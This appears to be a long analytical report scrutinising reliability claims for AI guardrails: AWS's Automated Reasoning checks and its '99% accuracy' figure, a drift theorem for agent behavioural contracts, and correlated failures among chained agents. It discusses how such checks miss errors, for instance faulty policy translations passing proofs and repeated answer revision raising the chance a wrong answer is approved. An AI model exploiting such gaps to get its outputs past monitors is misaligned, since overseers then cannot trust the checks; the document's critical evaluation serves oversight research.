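(The paper gives the accuracy as 42.4%, which is probably a rounding difference.)

A reader who sees "99.4%" alone can't tell a good checker from one that hardly ever approves anything. A checker's soundness score is perfect if it approves nothing and 67% if it approves everything. A checker that approved 3% of answers at random would score about 99.0% and just meet the target. ARc approved 10.6% of the answers and did much better than chance, since random approval at that rate would give a soundness of only 96.5%.

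LINC, an older research system that also combines language models with logic, scored higher than ARc on soundness, at 99.9%. It produced no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases, and each such failure on an incorrect answer counted as a correct rejection. Its recall was 6.6%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their soundness measure "rewards abstention" and is incomplete without recall. They report recall in the body of the paper, but their abstract gives the soundness figure without it.

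ARc made only 10 wrong approvals in 558 decisions, so the false positive rate is uncertain, with an exact 95% interval of 0.86% to 3.27%. That interval is too narrow because the 558 decisions come from three runs over the same 186 answers. The runs disagreed on at least one incorrect answer, since 10 is not a multiple of 3. If they had agreed completely, the test would have had only 186 independent trials and the upper limit would be about 5%. The answers also came from just 59 documents, and a mistake in translating one document could affect every answer about it.

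Soundness, like precision, depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. In the test, a third of the answers were incorrect. If a customer's chatbot were wrong only 5% of the time, and ARc's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, ARc would approve about 1,420 correct answers and 9 incorrect ones out of 10,000. Soundness would then be 99.9% and precision 99.4%. With a chatbot that is wrong half the time, soundness would still be 99.1%, but precision would fall to 89%. A customer with a good chatbot may therefore get more reliable approvals than the test suggests, but ARc would still approve only about one in seven of the correct answers.

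The chatbots' mistakes might also be harder to catch than the mistakes in the test. An and colleagues list this as a limitation, because mechanically altered answers may not resemble the errors language models make. Outsiders can't rerun the test because AWS has not published the altered answers.

### Whether the advertised 99% comes from this test

AWS's August 2025 announcement did not name a dataset or define "accuracy". The launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (AWS, 2025), walks through a mortgage policy but also gives no test data. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted the first version of the paper three months later, on November 12.

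The wording of the announcement doesn't match the paper's results. "Accuracy" in the ordinary sense was 42% on ConditionalQA-logic. Recall, which "detecting correct responses" seems to describe, was 15%. Only soundness exceeded 99%, so it is the most likely source of the figure. But Amazon may have used an earlier test, other data or another measure, and it hasn't published anything that shows which explanation is right. The comparisons in the current version of the paper must be newer than the announcement, because they use Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

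AWS has since narrowed the claim. *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, an AWS post about tools launched in June 2026, describes the checks as delivering up to 99% accuracy "on unambiguous translations" and cites the 2025 announcement for the figure. Neither the announcement nor the launch post contains that condition. The condition could matter a great deal, because it excludes from the accuracy calculation every answer on which the translating models disagreed. The published counts for ConditionalQA-logic don't separate those answers from the rest, so a reader can't calculate the accuracy with them excluded. AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, still advertises "up to 99% accuracy" without the condition, along with "provably truthful responses".

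### What the solver proves and what remains an estimate

When ARc returns "Valid", the solver has proved, barring a software bug, that the conclusion follows from the formal rules and premises. It has not proved that the language models correctly translated the policy document into those rules, or the chatbot's text into the premises and conclusion. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* states that the translation step "may contain errors" and that the validation is correct if the translation is. The product therefore offers a conditional guarantee, and the tests estimate how often its condition fails.

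AWS's tutorial on policy refinement shows how a faulty policy can produce a correct proof. A chatbot tells a part-time employee with eight months of service that she qualifies for parental leave. The models translate this correctly, and the solver returns "Valid" because one rule grants leave after six months and no rule excludes part-time staff. The company meant to exclude them, but an auditor who checked the proof would find no error in it.

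A translation can also leave something out. In the documentation's example, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, ARc might approve the statement. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as text it could not translate, but the customer's software has to check for that warning. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the product reports its findings but does not block answers. It also works only in English and does not protect against manipulated input.

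Comparing three translations reduces the errors but cannot prove that a translation is faithful. With a single translation, ARc approved 317 correct and 27 incorrect answers in the main test. Requiring all three to agree cut these to 169 and 10, removing 148 correct approvals along with 17 incorrect ones. About 10% of the removed approvals were wrong, compared with 5.6% of those that remained, so disagreement does indicate error, but only weakly. The models may also agree on the same mistake, as the nine judges in the first section often did. All three read the same variable descriptions, which AWS calls the most important factor in accurate translation, so a misleading description can cause the same error in all three translations.

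In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at AWS, studied wrong translations that the solver cannot expose. If a model writes "less than" where the text means "greater than", the solver may well return the same verdict as for the right translation. They collected 950 translations of 197 problems, and 260 of the translations differed in meaning from a reference translation but led to the same verdict. They then measured how often each detection method would rank a faithful translation above an unfaithful one, where guessing scores 50%. The solver's verdict scored exactly 50%, because the verdicts were identical. Checking how far five samples agreed scored 86%, and a model the researchers trained for the task scored 96%. ARc compares translations differently, so 86% is not an estimate of its performance, but the result does suggest that checking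 agreement catches many bad translations and misses some.

Another approach is to translate the logic back into English and then into logic again, and have a solver compare the two formal versions. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tried this on two Texas legal codes in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, and describe agreement as evidence of a faithful translation. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, a round-trip method scored 58%, little better than guessing.

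Byron Cook, the AWS scientist who leads this work and a co-author of the paper, seems to agree about where the difficulty lies. In Werner (2026), *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, he repeats the 99% figure, then names "getting autoformalization right" (automatically translating ordinary language into logic) as one of the field's biggest challenges. He adds that groups of people often can't agree on what their own rules mean, which no solver can fix.

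### What human checking of the policy adds

In the main test, ARc used policies that no person had corrected, which AWS advises customers not to do. An and colleagues therefore also tested ARc on Ryanair's refund policy, with and without human correction, using 62 test cases, 18 of which were incorrect answers.

The reviewers found that the policy says passengers may get a refund if a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but leaves unclear whether those who flew anyway can claim it. They also found that the automatic translation had made an absolute rule out of a passage denying refunds to people who didn't travel on a flight that operated. This contradicted a later passage that makes exceptions, including for passengers the airline refused to board.

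Correcting the rules raised recall from 25% to 45.5%, or from 11 to 20 of the 44 correct answers. Wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0, so the corrected policy has a reported soundness of 100%. With only 18 incorrect answers, however, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 15%. The reviewers had also run some of the tests while they were correcting the policy, and kept only about a third of them back. (The paper gives the earlier false positive rate as 8.7%, but 2 wrong approvals among 18 incorrect answers is 11.1%.)

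The gain in recall is the more convincing result, and it took several hours of work on one airline's refund policy. For a 274-page document, the software produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. An and colleagues point out that reading every rule would give strong assurance that the translation is right, but few customers will read that many. AWS now generates a "fidelity report" that scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document and links each rule to the sentences it came from. The links should make review easier, but the scores also need evidence that they are reliable.

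tecRacer's *The cure?* describes an outside trial of the product by a consultant at a firm that specialises in AWS products. The consultant invented an insurer that covers zombies and vampires, and ran the same test questions twice. ARc marked an answer about 51 zombies as valid in one run but flagged the translation as ambiguous in the other. The printed questions differ by one word ("hold" and "held"). The change was safe in that ARc withheld approval from a correct answer, but it would surprise a customer who expected mathematics to give the same result every time.

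AWS has since applied automated reasoning to actions as well as answers. Greenlight, which it launched in December 2026, blocks an AI agent's tool calls (requests to run a program or use a service) if they break company rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) uses the phrase "mathematical certainty" in describing the product. A tool call is a structured command, so it should be easier to translate into logic than a paragraph of advice. But the certainty covers only the rules a company includes, and it can leave out a rule about payments as easily as one about part-time staff.

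### The case for a checker that rejects most correct answers

An and colleagues defend the low recall by arguing that it means "more deferrals, not more failures", and that failures have much worse consequences. If a bank's chatbot wrongly promises a customer an interest-free loan, the bank may have to honour the promise or face a lawsuit. If ARc does not approve a correct answer, the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to an employee.

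The strength of this argument depends on how much a wrong approval costs the bank compared with a human review. An and colleagues also tested a panel of three language-model judgements that approved an answer only if all three agreed. The panel approved 366 correct and 30 incorrect answers, with a soundness of 98.2%. ARc therefore made 20 fewer wrong approvals but 197 fewer right ones. If each right approval saves one human review, ARc is the better choice when a wrong approval costs more than about ten reviews. Above about 17 reviews, the bank should use neither and have employees review everything, because ARc makes one wrong approval for every 17 right ones. These thresholds assume that a third of the answers are incorrect, as in the test. For a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, they rise to about 90 and 160 reviews.

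The panel could also have met the 99% target without becoming any better at judging. Randomly discarding 54% of its approvals would leave about 169 right and 14 wrong ones, for a soundness of 99.2%. ARc gave 10 wrong approvals, but chance could easily explain a difference that small. ARc's clearer advantage is that its approvals, unlike the panel's votes, come with the rules and formal translation behind them, so an auditor can find out why it approved an answer.

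An and colleagues write that, at 99.4% soundness, "Valid" verdicts give enough assurance to reduce the need for review. This step in the argument is weaker because that assurance depends on precision, the share of "Valid" verdicts that are correct. Precision was 94.4% in the test, so about one approved answer in 18 was wrong. To decide whether it can stop reviewing approved answers, a bank would need to recalculate precision for how often its own chatbot is wrong.

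An and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can revise rejected answers, using human-corrected customer policies from six businesses. A language model rewrote each unapproved answer using ARc's explanation. After three rounds, the share of answers marked "Valid" rose from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from answers that had omitted a condition, and the scenarios in ARc's feedback pointed to what was missing. Ambiguous translations were harder to repair and often needed a change to the policy rules instead.

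But ARc itself classified the revised answers as valid or not, so the rise to 46% doesn't show that the answers became correct. Repeated attempts also give a wrong answer more chances to pass. If an answer stayed wrong through three revisions, and ARc had an independent 1.8% chance of approving it at each of the four checks, the chance of a wrong approval would be about 7%.

An and colleagues ran a second revision experiment on ConditionalQA-logic with outside judges. After up to ten rounds of revision, ARc approved 23.6% of the answers, up from 10.5%. One judge, a language model given instructions from the FACTS Grounding benchmark, put soundness at 93.9%. The remaining 6.1% is the share of all answers that ARc approved and the judge rejected, which is about a quarter of ARc's approvals. But the judge is unreliable enough that it might reject a quarter of the approvals even if all of them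 were right, since it rejected 29% of the correct answers in the main test. The experiment therefore can't show how many of ARc's approvals were correct.

The best evidence comes from the 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the documents, because approving any answer to them is a mistake. After the revisions, ARc had approved answers to 1 of the 14, the panel to 9, and each of the three other methods to all 14. ARc was therefore by far the most cautious of the five, although 1 in 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 34%.

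## A theorem and a measurement behind "drift below 0.27" in an agent framework

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a framework for keeping AI agents within written rules and offers a theorem about how an agent behaves over time. Varun Pratap Bhardwaj, a solution architect at Accenture, posted the 71-page paper online in February 2026. The abstract mentions a "Drift Bounds Theorem" and then reports that agents under the framework "bound behavioral drift to D* < 0.27 across extended sessions". The 0.27 is a measurement, the highest value from a set of test conversations, rounded up. A reader would naturally assume it came from the theorem, because D* is the theorem's symbol for the level at which drift settles.

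In this framework, an agent's "contract" lists hard rules that it must never break, such as not leaking personal information, and soft rules that it may break if it recovers within a few steps, such as keeping a professional tone. Bhardwaj had language models play a financial adviser under a contract with twelve rules. In contracted sessions, the model saw the rules in its prompt, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each reply against all twelve. The software asked once for a corrected version when a reply broke a soft rule, but only logged violations of hard rules. In uncontracted sessions, the model got the same tasks without the rules or the corrections.

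### How the drift score works

The drift score D combines two measures of misbehaviour:

D = 0.6 × (share of rules broken) + 0.4 × (Jensen–Shannon divergence)

The weights, withheld from the first paper, appear in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a follow-up mainly about whether agents fail independently of one another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often the agent takes each kind of action with how often it did so in a well-behaved reference session. It is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the two sessions have no kind of action in common.

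Suppose an adviser gave advice in half of its replies and asked questions in the other half during the reference session, and now gives advice in 90%. The divergence is about 0.147. If the adviser also breaks one of the twelve rules, D is 0.6 × 0.083 + 0.4 × 0.147, or about 0.11. The second term gives early warning, because an agent's habits may change before it breaks a rule.

The paper's drift scores appear to leave out the second term and measure only the share of rule checks that the agent failed. A six-turn session with twelve rules involves 72 checks. GPT-5.2 broke 6.07 rules per session on average and Mistral Large 3 broke 11.06. Dividing by 72 gives 0.084 and 0.154, which match their reported drift. The same division reproduces the drift of all seven models in the main experiment. The full formula would give these results only if the divergence equaled the share of failed checks for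 every model, which seems unlikely.

That share counts a leak of personal data and a lapse of tone equally. An agent that broke three hard rules in every reply would have a drift of 0.25, which is below 0.27. Mistral Large 3 broke 4.23 hard rules per six-turn session, although Bhardwaj defines even one as a breach of contract. The abstract reports hard-rule compliance of 88–100%, which sounds better because the denominator is individual rule checks. A company deploying the agent would probably want to know the share of sessions without a breach.

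### What follows from the drift equation

Bhardwaj models drift with a standard equation for a quantity that random shocks disturb and a restoring force pulls back, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

In each short interval dt, drift rises by a fixed amount α, falls in proportion to its current size at rate γ, and receives a random nudge whose typical size depends on σ. Bhardwaj interprets α as the agent's natural tendency to stray and γ as the strength of the contract's corrections. The random nudges average out to zero, so the average drift m obeys a simpler equation:

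dm/dt = α − γm

The average stops changing when α = γm, which means that it settles at m = α/γ. If it starts at m₀, its value at time t is:

m(t) = α/γ + (m₀ − α/γ)e^(−γt)

For example, drift settles around 0.2 when α = 0.02 and γ = 0.1 per turn. The derivation is correct, and mathematicians have known the result for decades.

Bhardwaj then points out that expected drift stays below 1 if γ exceeds α. This bound is vacuous. Both parts of D lie between 0 and 1 by definition, so average drift cannot exceed 1 for any agent, with or without a contract. If someone measured α and γ and found that α was larger, the equation would predict an impossible average above 1, so it would not describe the score. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that the equation allows values outside the range from 0 to 1, but they still present "γ exceeds α" as the theorem's design criterion.

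Other parts of the theorem are more useful. Once drift has settled, the probability that it exceeds its average by more than η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²). In the example above, if σ is 0.02, the chance that drift is above 0.27 at a given moment is at most 29%. This limit is meaningful, but calculating it requires values of α, γ and σ for the agent in question and a reason to think they will stay the same.

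The paper also includes a rule for choosing γ. To keep drift below 0.27 at least 95% of the time in the same example, the exact version requires a γ of 0.118 per turn. Bhardwaj adds a simplified version, which is wrong because its answer depends on the unit of time. It gives 0.165 per turn if the designer counts in single turns and 0.103 per turn if in blocks of ten. The follow-up restates the theorem without either version of the rule.

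The theorem and the experiments may also concern two different quantities with the same name. Bhardwaj defines D in the equation as the Jensen–Shannon divergence alone, but as far as the published numbers show, the measured scores reflect only broken rules.

### Where 0.27 comes from

The figure comes from an experiment on longer conversations. Four models each had 30 contracted and 30 uncontracted sessions of twelve turns, all on the same ten financial-advice tasks. For the contracted sessions, Bhardwaj reports the average drift, the peak drift and the success rate of the corrections. A separate chart gives the values of γ and the long-run level α/γ that best fit each model's curve.

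| Model | Average drift | Peak drift | Fitted long-run level | Fitted γ | Successful corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.109 | 0.169 | 0.500 | 0.02 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.180 | 0.253 | 0.349 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.069 | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.198 | 0.264 | 0.259 | 0.21 | 17% |

The bound "D* < 0.27" comes from the highest peak, 0.264. But D* is the long-run level, and the fitted long-run level is above 0.27 for three of the four models. Two of the fitted levels are exactly 0.500, which suggests the fitting software hit a preset maximum. If so, the data did not determine where drift would settle for those two models.

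The peaks are also averages over sessions. If drift is the share of twelve rules broken, one session's score at one turn must be a multiple of 1/12, such as 0.250 or 0.333. None of the four peaks is a multiple of 1/12, but all four are possible averages over 30 sessions. For example, 95 broken rules in 360 checks give 0.264. Bhardwaj writes that GPT-5.2's drift rose to 0.169 by turn 12. This is the model's peak in the table, so the peaks appear to be the highest points of the averaged curves.

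If every Mistral session had broken three rules or fewer at the peak turn, the average could not have exceeded 0.250, so at least one session broke four or more and scored at least 0.333. The same reasoning applies to Claude Opus 4.6, whose peak was 0.253. If drift is the share of rules broken, then "drift below 0.27" did not hold for every session, even in the experiment that produced it.

A bound on single sessions would need more data. Even if all 30 sessions with one model had stayed below some limit, the exact formula for a test without failures would give only an upper bound of about 10% on the share of similar sessions that exceed it. The effective number of trials is probably smaller than 30, because the sessions consisted of ten tasks repeated three times each.

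### Drift that was still rising when the sessions ended

Bhardwaj concludes that the experiment confirms the equation and that contracts prevent runaway drift. The shape of the measured curves is evidence against the first conclusion. In the equation, average drift that starts below its long-run level rises fastest at first and then levels off, but the measured curves were flat in the first half of the session and rose in the second.

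This is clearest in GPT-5.2's scores. Its drift stayed at about 0.083, or one broken rule per turn, for the first eight turns. Since the average over all twelve turns was 0.109, the last four must have averaged about 0.16, or two broken rules per turn, which looks like a step from one level to another. One possible cause is the contract's soft limit on cost, which a long conversation would eventually exceed, but Bhardwaj does not say which rules the models broke.

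The fit is also weak evidence. R², the share of a curve's variation that a fitted formula reproduces, ranged from 0.49 to 0.75 and was 0.675 for GPT-5.2. A straight line fitted to data that is flat except for one jump after turn 8 would have an R² of about 0.67, so the equation did no better than a formula in which drift never levels off. With γ at 0.02, the fitted curve is nearly straight over twelve turns. If GPT-5.2's drift continued from 0.169 along that curve, it would pass 0.27 at around turn 30.

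The fitted values of γ do not behave like a measure of correction either. Mistral Large 3 had the highest γ, about ten times that of GPT-5.2, but only 17% of its corrections succeeded, compared with all of GPT-5.2's. If γ measured how strongly the contract pulls an agent back, GPT-5.2 should have the higher value.

Another calculation in the paper also depends on how often corrections succeed. An agent that obeys its rules with 99% probability at each of 100 steps has a 36.6% chance of never breaking one. Bhardwaj shows that if 95% of corrections succeed, the chance of ending with no uncorrected violation is at least 95%, and describes the change as one from "unreliable to deployable". At Mistral's 17% success rate, the same formula guarantees only 17%, though the exact figure is 43% if steps are independent, as the paper assumes. The calculation is valid, but its encouraging result comes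 from the 95% success rate that Bhardwaj chose for the example.

Testing whether contracts limit drift requires comparing drift with and without them. Bhardwaj predicted that drift would grow without limit in the uncontracted sessions, but the drift score cannot exceed 1. The paper gives no drift figures for those sessions, on the grounds that without a contract there is nothing to measure drift against. However, the judging model had scored the uncontracted sessions on the same rules for other purposes. In the main experiment, those scores imply an average drift of about 0.03 without a contract and 0.10 with one.

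### A baseline that could not show the effect

That difference comes from the soft rules. In the main experiment, each of seven models from six companies had 30 contracted and 30 uncontracted sessions of six turns. Contracted agents broke between 5.2 and 6.8 soft rules per session, and uncontracted agents between 0 and 0.3. Bhardwaj calls this the "transparency effect" and argues that the violations were always there but nobody could see them until a contract defined them. He compares this to writing tests for a program, which reveals bugs but does not create them.

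The argument assumes that nobody checked the uncontracted sessions for soft violations. But Bhardwaj describes the same evaluator applying the same rules to both sets of transcripts and finding almost no soft violations in the uncontracted ones. If that is right, giving agents the rules made them break the rules far more often. The follow-up supports the reading that the uncontracted sessions were not checked. Bhardwaj and colleagues write there that the baseline detects about zero soft violations "by construction", because an agent without the monitoring has no way to report one. In that case, the comparison shows only that agents need the monitoring to report soft violations.

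Bhardwaj kept a full transcript of every session, so a judge who did not know which sessions had contracts could settle the matter by scoring them all on all twelve rules.

The effect sizes are another sign that something is wrong with the comparison. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Bhardwaj reports values from 6.7 to 33.8. One set of counts exactly reproduces the highest value, which is for GPT-5.2: 28 contracted sessions with six soft violations, two with seven, and 30 uncontracted sessions with none. The difference is 6.07, the spread is 0.18, and d is 33.8. The spread is tiny because GPT-5.2 broke one soft rule in almost every contracted reply and none in the uncontracted ones. When an outcome barely varies within each group, d can grow without limit, and it doesn't show whether the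 contract was useful.

The p-values, all below 0.0001, have the same limitation. They show that chance alone would almost never produce such a difference, but not whether the contract reveals violations, the contract causes them, or nobody scored the baseline properly.

The hard rules provide a fairer test because both groups could fail it. Bhardwaj reports average compliance of 97.3% with contracts and 96.1% without. Mistral Large 3 improved from 83.8% to 88.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 91.4% to 94.6%, while the other five models showed no statistically significant change. The software did not correct hard violations, so the improvement probably came from listing the rules in the prompt, which requires neither a drift theorem nor a monitor.

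All these counts also depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which was itself one of the seven models tested. Bhardwaj describes a study in which a human expert reviewed 7,200 of the judge's verdicts, and says the discussion section will report how often the expert and the judge agreed, but that section gives no such figures.

### Identical drift with the rules removed

In an ablation study, researchers remove one part of a system at a time to see what each contributes. Bhardwaj tested five versions of the contract on four models, with 30 sessions for each combination. The results for GPT-5.2 are typical. The last column is a composite reliability score from 0 to 1.

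| Version of the contract | Soft violations per session | Average drift | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6.07 | 0.084 | 0.949 |
| Hard rules only | 0 | 0.084 | 0.975 |
| Soft rules only | 6.07 | 0.084 | 0.741 |
| No rules, drift tracking only | 0 | 0.084 | 0.975 |
| All rules, no corrections | 6.07 | 0.084 | 0.741 |

Average drift is the same to three decimal places in all five versions, and each of the other three models also has the same average drift across versions. Bhardwaj explains that drift tracking works on the agent's actions and ignores the rules. But by the paper's definition, broken rules make up the larger part of the score. When the contract contains no rules, that part must be zero, so drift should fall unless a change in the agent's actions exactly offsets the loss. The value 0.084 is also what 6.07 broken rules in 72 checks would give, yet it appears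 even in the versions that supposedly had no broken rules.

The sessions don't look independent either. Bhardwaj writes that each version had its own sessions with a different prompt, for a total of 600 sessions. Language models vary their answers from run to run, so five sets of 30 sessions would almost certainly differ in the third decimal place. The violation counts also match wherever the same rules applied.

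Token use, the amount of text the models processed, suggests the same thing. The main experiment used 10.3 million tokens for 420 sessions, or about 24,500 per session. The ablation used 3.11 million, which is about 5,200 per session if there were 600 sessions, but 25,900 if there were 120. The most likely explanation is that Bhardwaj ran 30 sessions per model, for a total of 120, and scored each one five times with different rules switched off. In that case, the paper's total would be 1,500 sessions instead of 1,980. Bhardwaj specifically denies doing this, and only the session records could show what happened.

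Neither possibility supports the claim about drift. If the sessions were separate, drift was just as low without rules or corrections, so the contract did not keep it low. If they were the same sessions scored repeatedly, the ablation could not have detected any effect of the contract on behaviour.

### A reliability score that rises when checking stops

The ablation table also shows how a composite score can mislead. Bhardwaj's reliability index is a weighted sum of compliance, low drift, recovery and performance under stress. The follow-up gives the weights as 35%, 25%, 20% and 20%, but describes the third part as the frequency of violations instead of recovery.

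The index went up when Bhardwaj removed the soft rules, from 0.949 to 0.975 for GPT-5.2. An agent with no soft rules can't break any, so it gets full marks on them, and a company could raise its score by deleting soft rules. To Bhardwaj's credit, the paper points out the increase and explains that "less monitoring produces better-looking numbers, not better behavior".

Bhardwaj gives more emphasis to the fall of about 0.2 when corrections are removed, and treats its consistency across the four models as evidence of how much recovery contributes. But recovery has a weight of 0.20 in the index. If the recovery score drops from its maximum to zero, the index must fall by 0.20 for every model, however the agents behave.

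For all seven models in the main experiment, the index can be calculated from drift alone:

reliability = 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − drift)

The compliance and drift parts, 60% of the total, both measure broken rules. Every model appears to have received full marks on the other 40%. The formula also fits the twelve-turn sessions, where Mistral Large 3 scored 0.881, so the model seems to have received full marks for recovery even though 83% of its corrections failed. Under this formula, an agent that broke every rule in every reply would score 0.4. Bhardwaj also reports that all seven models exceeded 0.90, but this is the same finding as drift below 0.167, so it is not further evidence.

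Later results from the same software don't fit the formula. The project page for AgentAssert, the library that implements the framework, reports one shopping session for each of three models. Their drift was between 0.020 and 0.034, for which the formula gives a reliability of at least 0.98, but the reported scores are 0.688 to 0.823, all below the project's own deployment threshold of 0.90. GPT-5.3 broke no hard rules but scored lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke four and Mistral Large 3 broke five by inventing product availability, yet both scored above 0.8. The page describes these results as consistent with the paper, but a buyer who relied on the scores would choose either of the models that invented product availability over GPT-5.3.

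### What publication adds to the evidence

The paper's DOI, a permanent identifier that makes it easy to find and cite, establishes only that the document exists, though readers associate DOIs with reliable research. Anyone can get one by uploading a file to a public repository such as Zenodo, as Bhardwaj did.

The paper is also a preprint on arXiv, a server where researchers post work before peer review. The posting shows what Bhardwaj claimed and when. Moderators check that submissions are on topic and look like scholarship, but they don't referee the results. The AgentAssert page nevertheless says that the framework's proofs and experiments appear in "a peer-reviewed paper", and links to the preprint. A referee might have noticed the identical drift scores, or that one reference has an identifier ending in five zeros, which looks like a placeholder.

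The project page also promises enforcement "with mathematical guarantees" and lists the drift equation among the framework's six pillars. But in the follow-up's list of formulas, Bhardwaj and colleagues mark the equation and its theorem as "theory only", meaning that the released software does not use them, so the theorem could be true and still have no effect on any agent that runs the software.

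The project page's score of 100% on a benchmark of 293 scenarios needs similar care. Bhardwaj explains in the paper, which used an earlier set of 200, that the scenarios are artificial records with the violations already marked. The test, which involves no language model, therefore checks whether the software applies its own rules correctly. The abstract is less clear because it describes "a benchmark of 200 scenarios across 7 models", although the live sessions used ten tasks in a single domain.

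At first, outsiders could not check much of this. Bhardwaj had a patent pending and withheld the weights, the algorithms and the thresholds. He says repeatedly in the paper that drift stayed well below an alert threshold fixed in advance, but he never gives the threshold, so readers can't test the claim. In the August follow-up, Bhardwaj and two co-authors withdrew the patent claim, printed the missing formulas and released the code. Outsiders could then discover that the reliability index repeats the drift score.

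The follow-up also seems to contain the only published criticism of the original results. Besides the remark about the baseline, Bhardwaj and colleagues state that they have not tested the drift equation and that none of their new experiments estimates α, γ or σ. But a table in the paper still lists drift below 0.27 as "bounded, per the drift theorem".

Other researchers have repeated the claim without testing it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) credits the framework with "per-agent behavioural assurances", and *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) credits it with "strict drift limits". Both mentions are single sentences in surveys of related work, where authors rarely check the results they cite, so they shouldn't be counted as independent support for the claim in Bhardwaj's abstract.

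Drift scores from different frameworks are not comparable either. Bhardwaj contrasts D with the Agent Stability Index, which tracks changes in a numerical representation of the model's output between sessions. A limit of 0.27 on one score does not limit the other, because an agent could change its wording a lot without breaking any rules, or break the same rule in the same words in every session.

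*Bounded Loops* takes a more cautious approach. Its theorem concerns the recorded ledger of one run and assumes nothing about how the agent behaves, so it doesn't require estimates of the agent's tendency to stray or the strength of correction. But the theorem doesn't predict what will happen in the next run. It also depends on code that checks the agent's work and can be wrong, so the paper measures how often this checker accepts broken work.

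## Multiplying the reliability of several agents

Companies often divide a job among several AI agents, so that one plans, another does the work and a third reviews it. To estimate how reliable the whole arrangement is, developers commonly take a success rate for each part and multiply. Bhardwaj does this in the same paper as the drift theorem. If five agents each keep to their contracts 95% of the time, and each of the four handoffs between them succeeds 98% of the time, the chain's reliability is

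0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.714

or about 71%. *GraphFlow* (2026), which describes a system for automating multi-step workflows, starts from a measured rate. Its software created orders in an electronic health record successfully in 97.08% of attempts, so ten such calls in a row would all succeed about 74% of the time.

A similar formula covers backups, where only one component has to work. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of two providers succeeds as 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their success rates. By this formula, if two checkers each miss 1% of harmful actions, the same action would get past both only 1 time in 10,000.

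Both formulas assume independence, meaning that one component's failure does not change the probability that another fails. *AOS* warns that this assumption is often false because components share models, data or infrastructure. Bhardwaj stated independence as a condition of the first paper's theorem on chains and wrote that agents satisfy it if they run on separate instances of a model or use different providers, but the paper does not test this claim.

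### Two agents that fail on the same missions

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the test in the follow-up, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. The main experiment had 18,000 missions, short retail and financial tasks such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. In each mission, one agent handed its work to another, and both had to satisfy their contracts. Fixed code, rather than a language model, scored the results.

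The first agent was always Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. The second was another copy of Mistral Small in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same vendor in 6,000, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in the other 6,000. Bhardwaj and colleagues preregistered the experiment by recording their hypotheses, sample sizes and planned analysis before they generated any results.

| Second agent | Both failed | Prediction if independent | Overlap | Odds ratio |
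|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different vendor | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% | 107 |

The overlap is the number of missions on which both agents failed, as a share of those on which at least one failed. The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It is 1 for independent agents.

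With two copies of Mistral Small, the first failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. Multiplying these rates predicts that both would fail on 14.6%, but both failed on 36.3%. When the first copy failed, the second succeeded only 8% of the time. Separate instances of one model therefore did not satisfy the independence assumption, contrary to what Bhardwaj had written in the first paper.

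In a handoff, poor work by the first agent can make the second one fail, even if the two have nothing in common. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked for this in smaller tests where agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. Two copies of Mistral Small still had an overlap of about 83–85%, so poor handoffs can't be the whole explanation.

Some missions may have been too hard for any of these models. The settings also favoured agreement, because the researchers kept the randomness of the answers low and cut every answer off at 160 tokens, or a little over 100 words. The cause may not matter to a company that wants to know how often both its agents will fail. But others can't reuse the 90% figure, because the overlap could be quite different with other missions or settings.

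Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that the association would weaken when the second agent used a different model from the same vendor, and weaken further when it used a model from a different vendor. Changing the model did weaken it, but also changing the vendor had no consistent effect. The overlap was higher with the different vendor's model, partly because the same vendor's smaller Mistral model was weak and failed on 757 missions where the first agent succeeded, which lowered its overlap. The odds ratio, which is less sensitive to such differences in ability, fell from 131 to 107, but this could be due to chance.

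The experiment used only one model for each condition, so it can't show that vendors never matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong. But using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

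### Safe for a chain, unsafe for a backup

Whether false independence makes a system look better or worse than it is depends on how the agents are connected. For two agents with success rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + c

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + c

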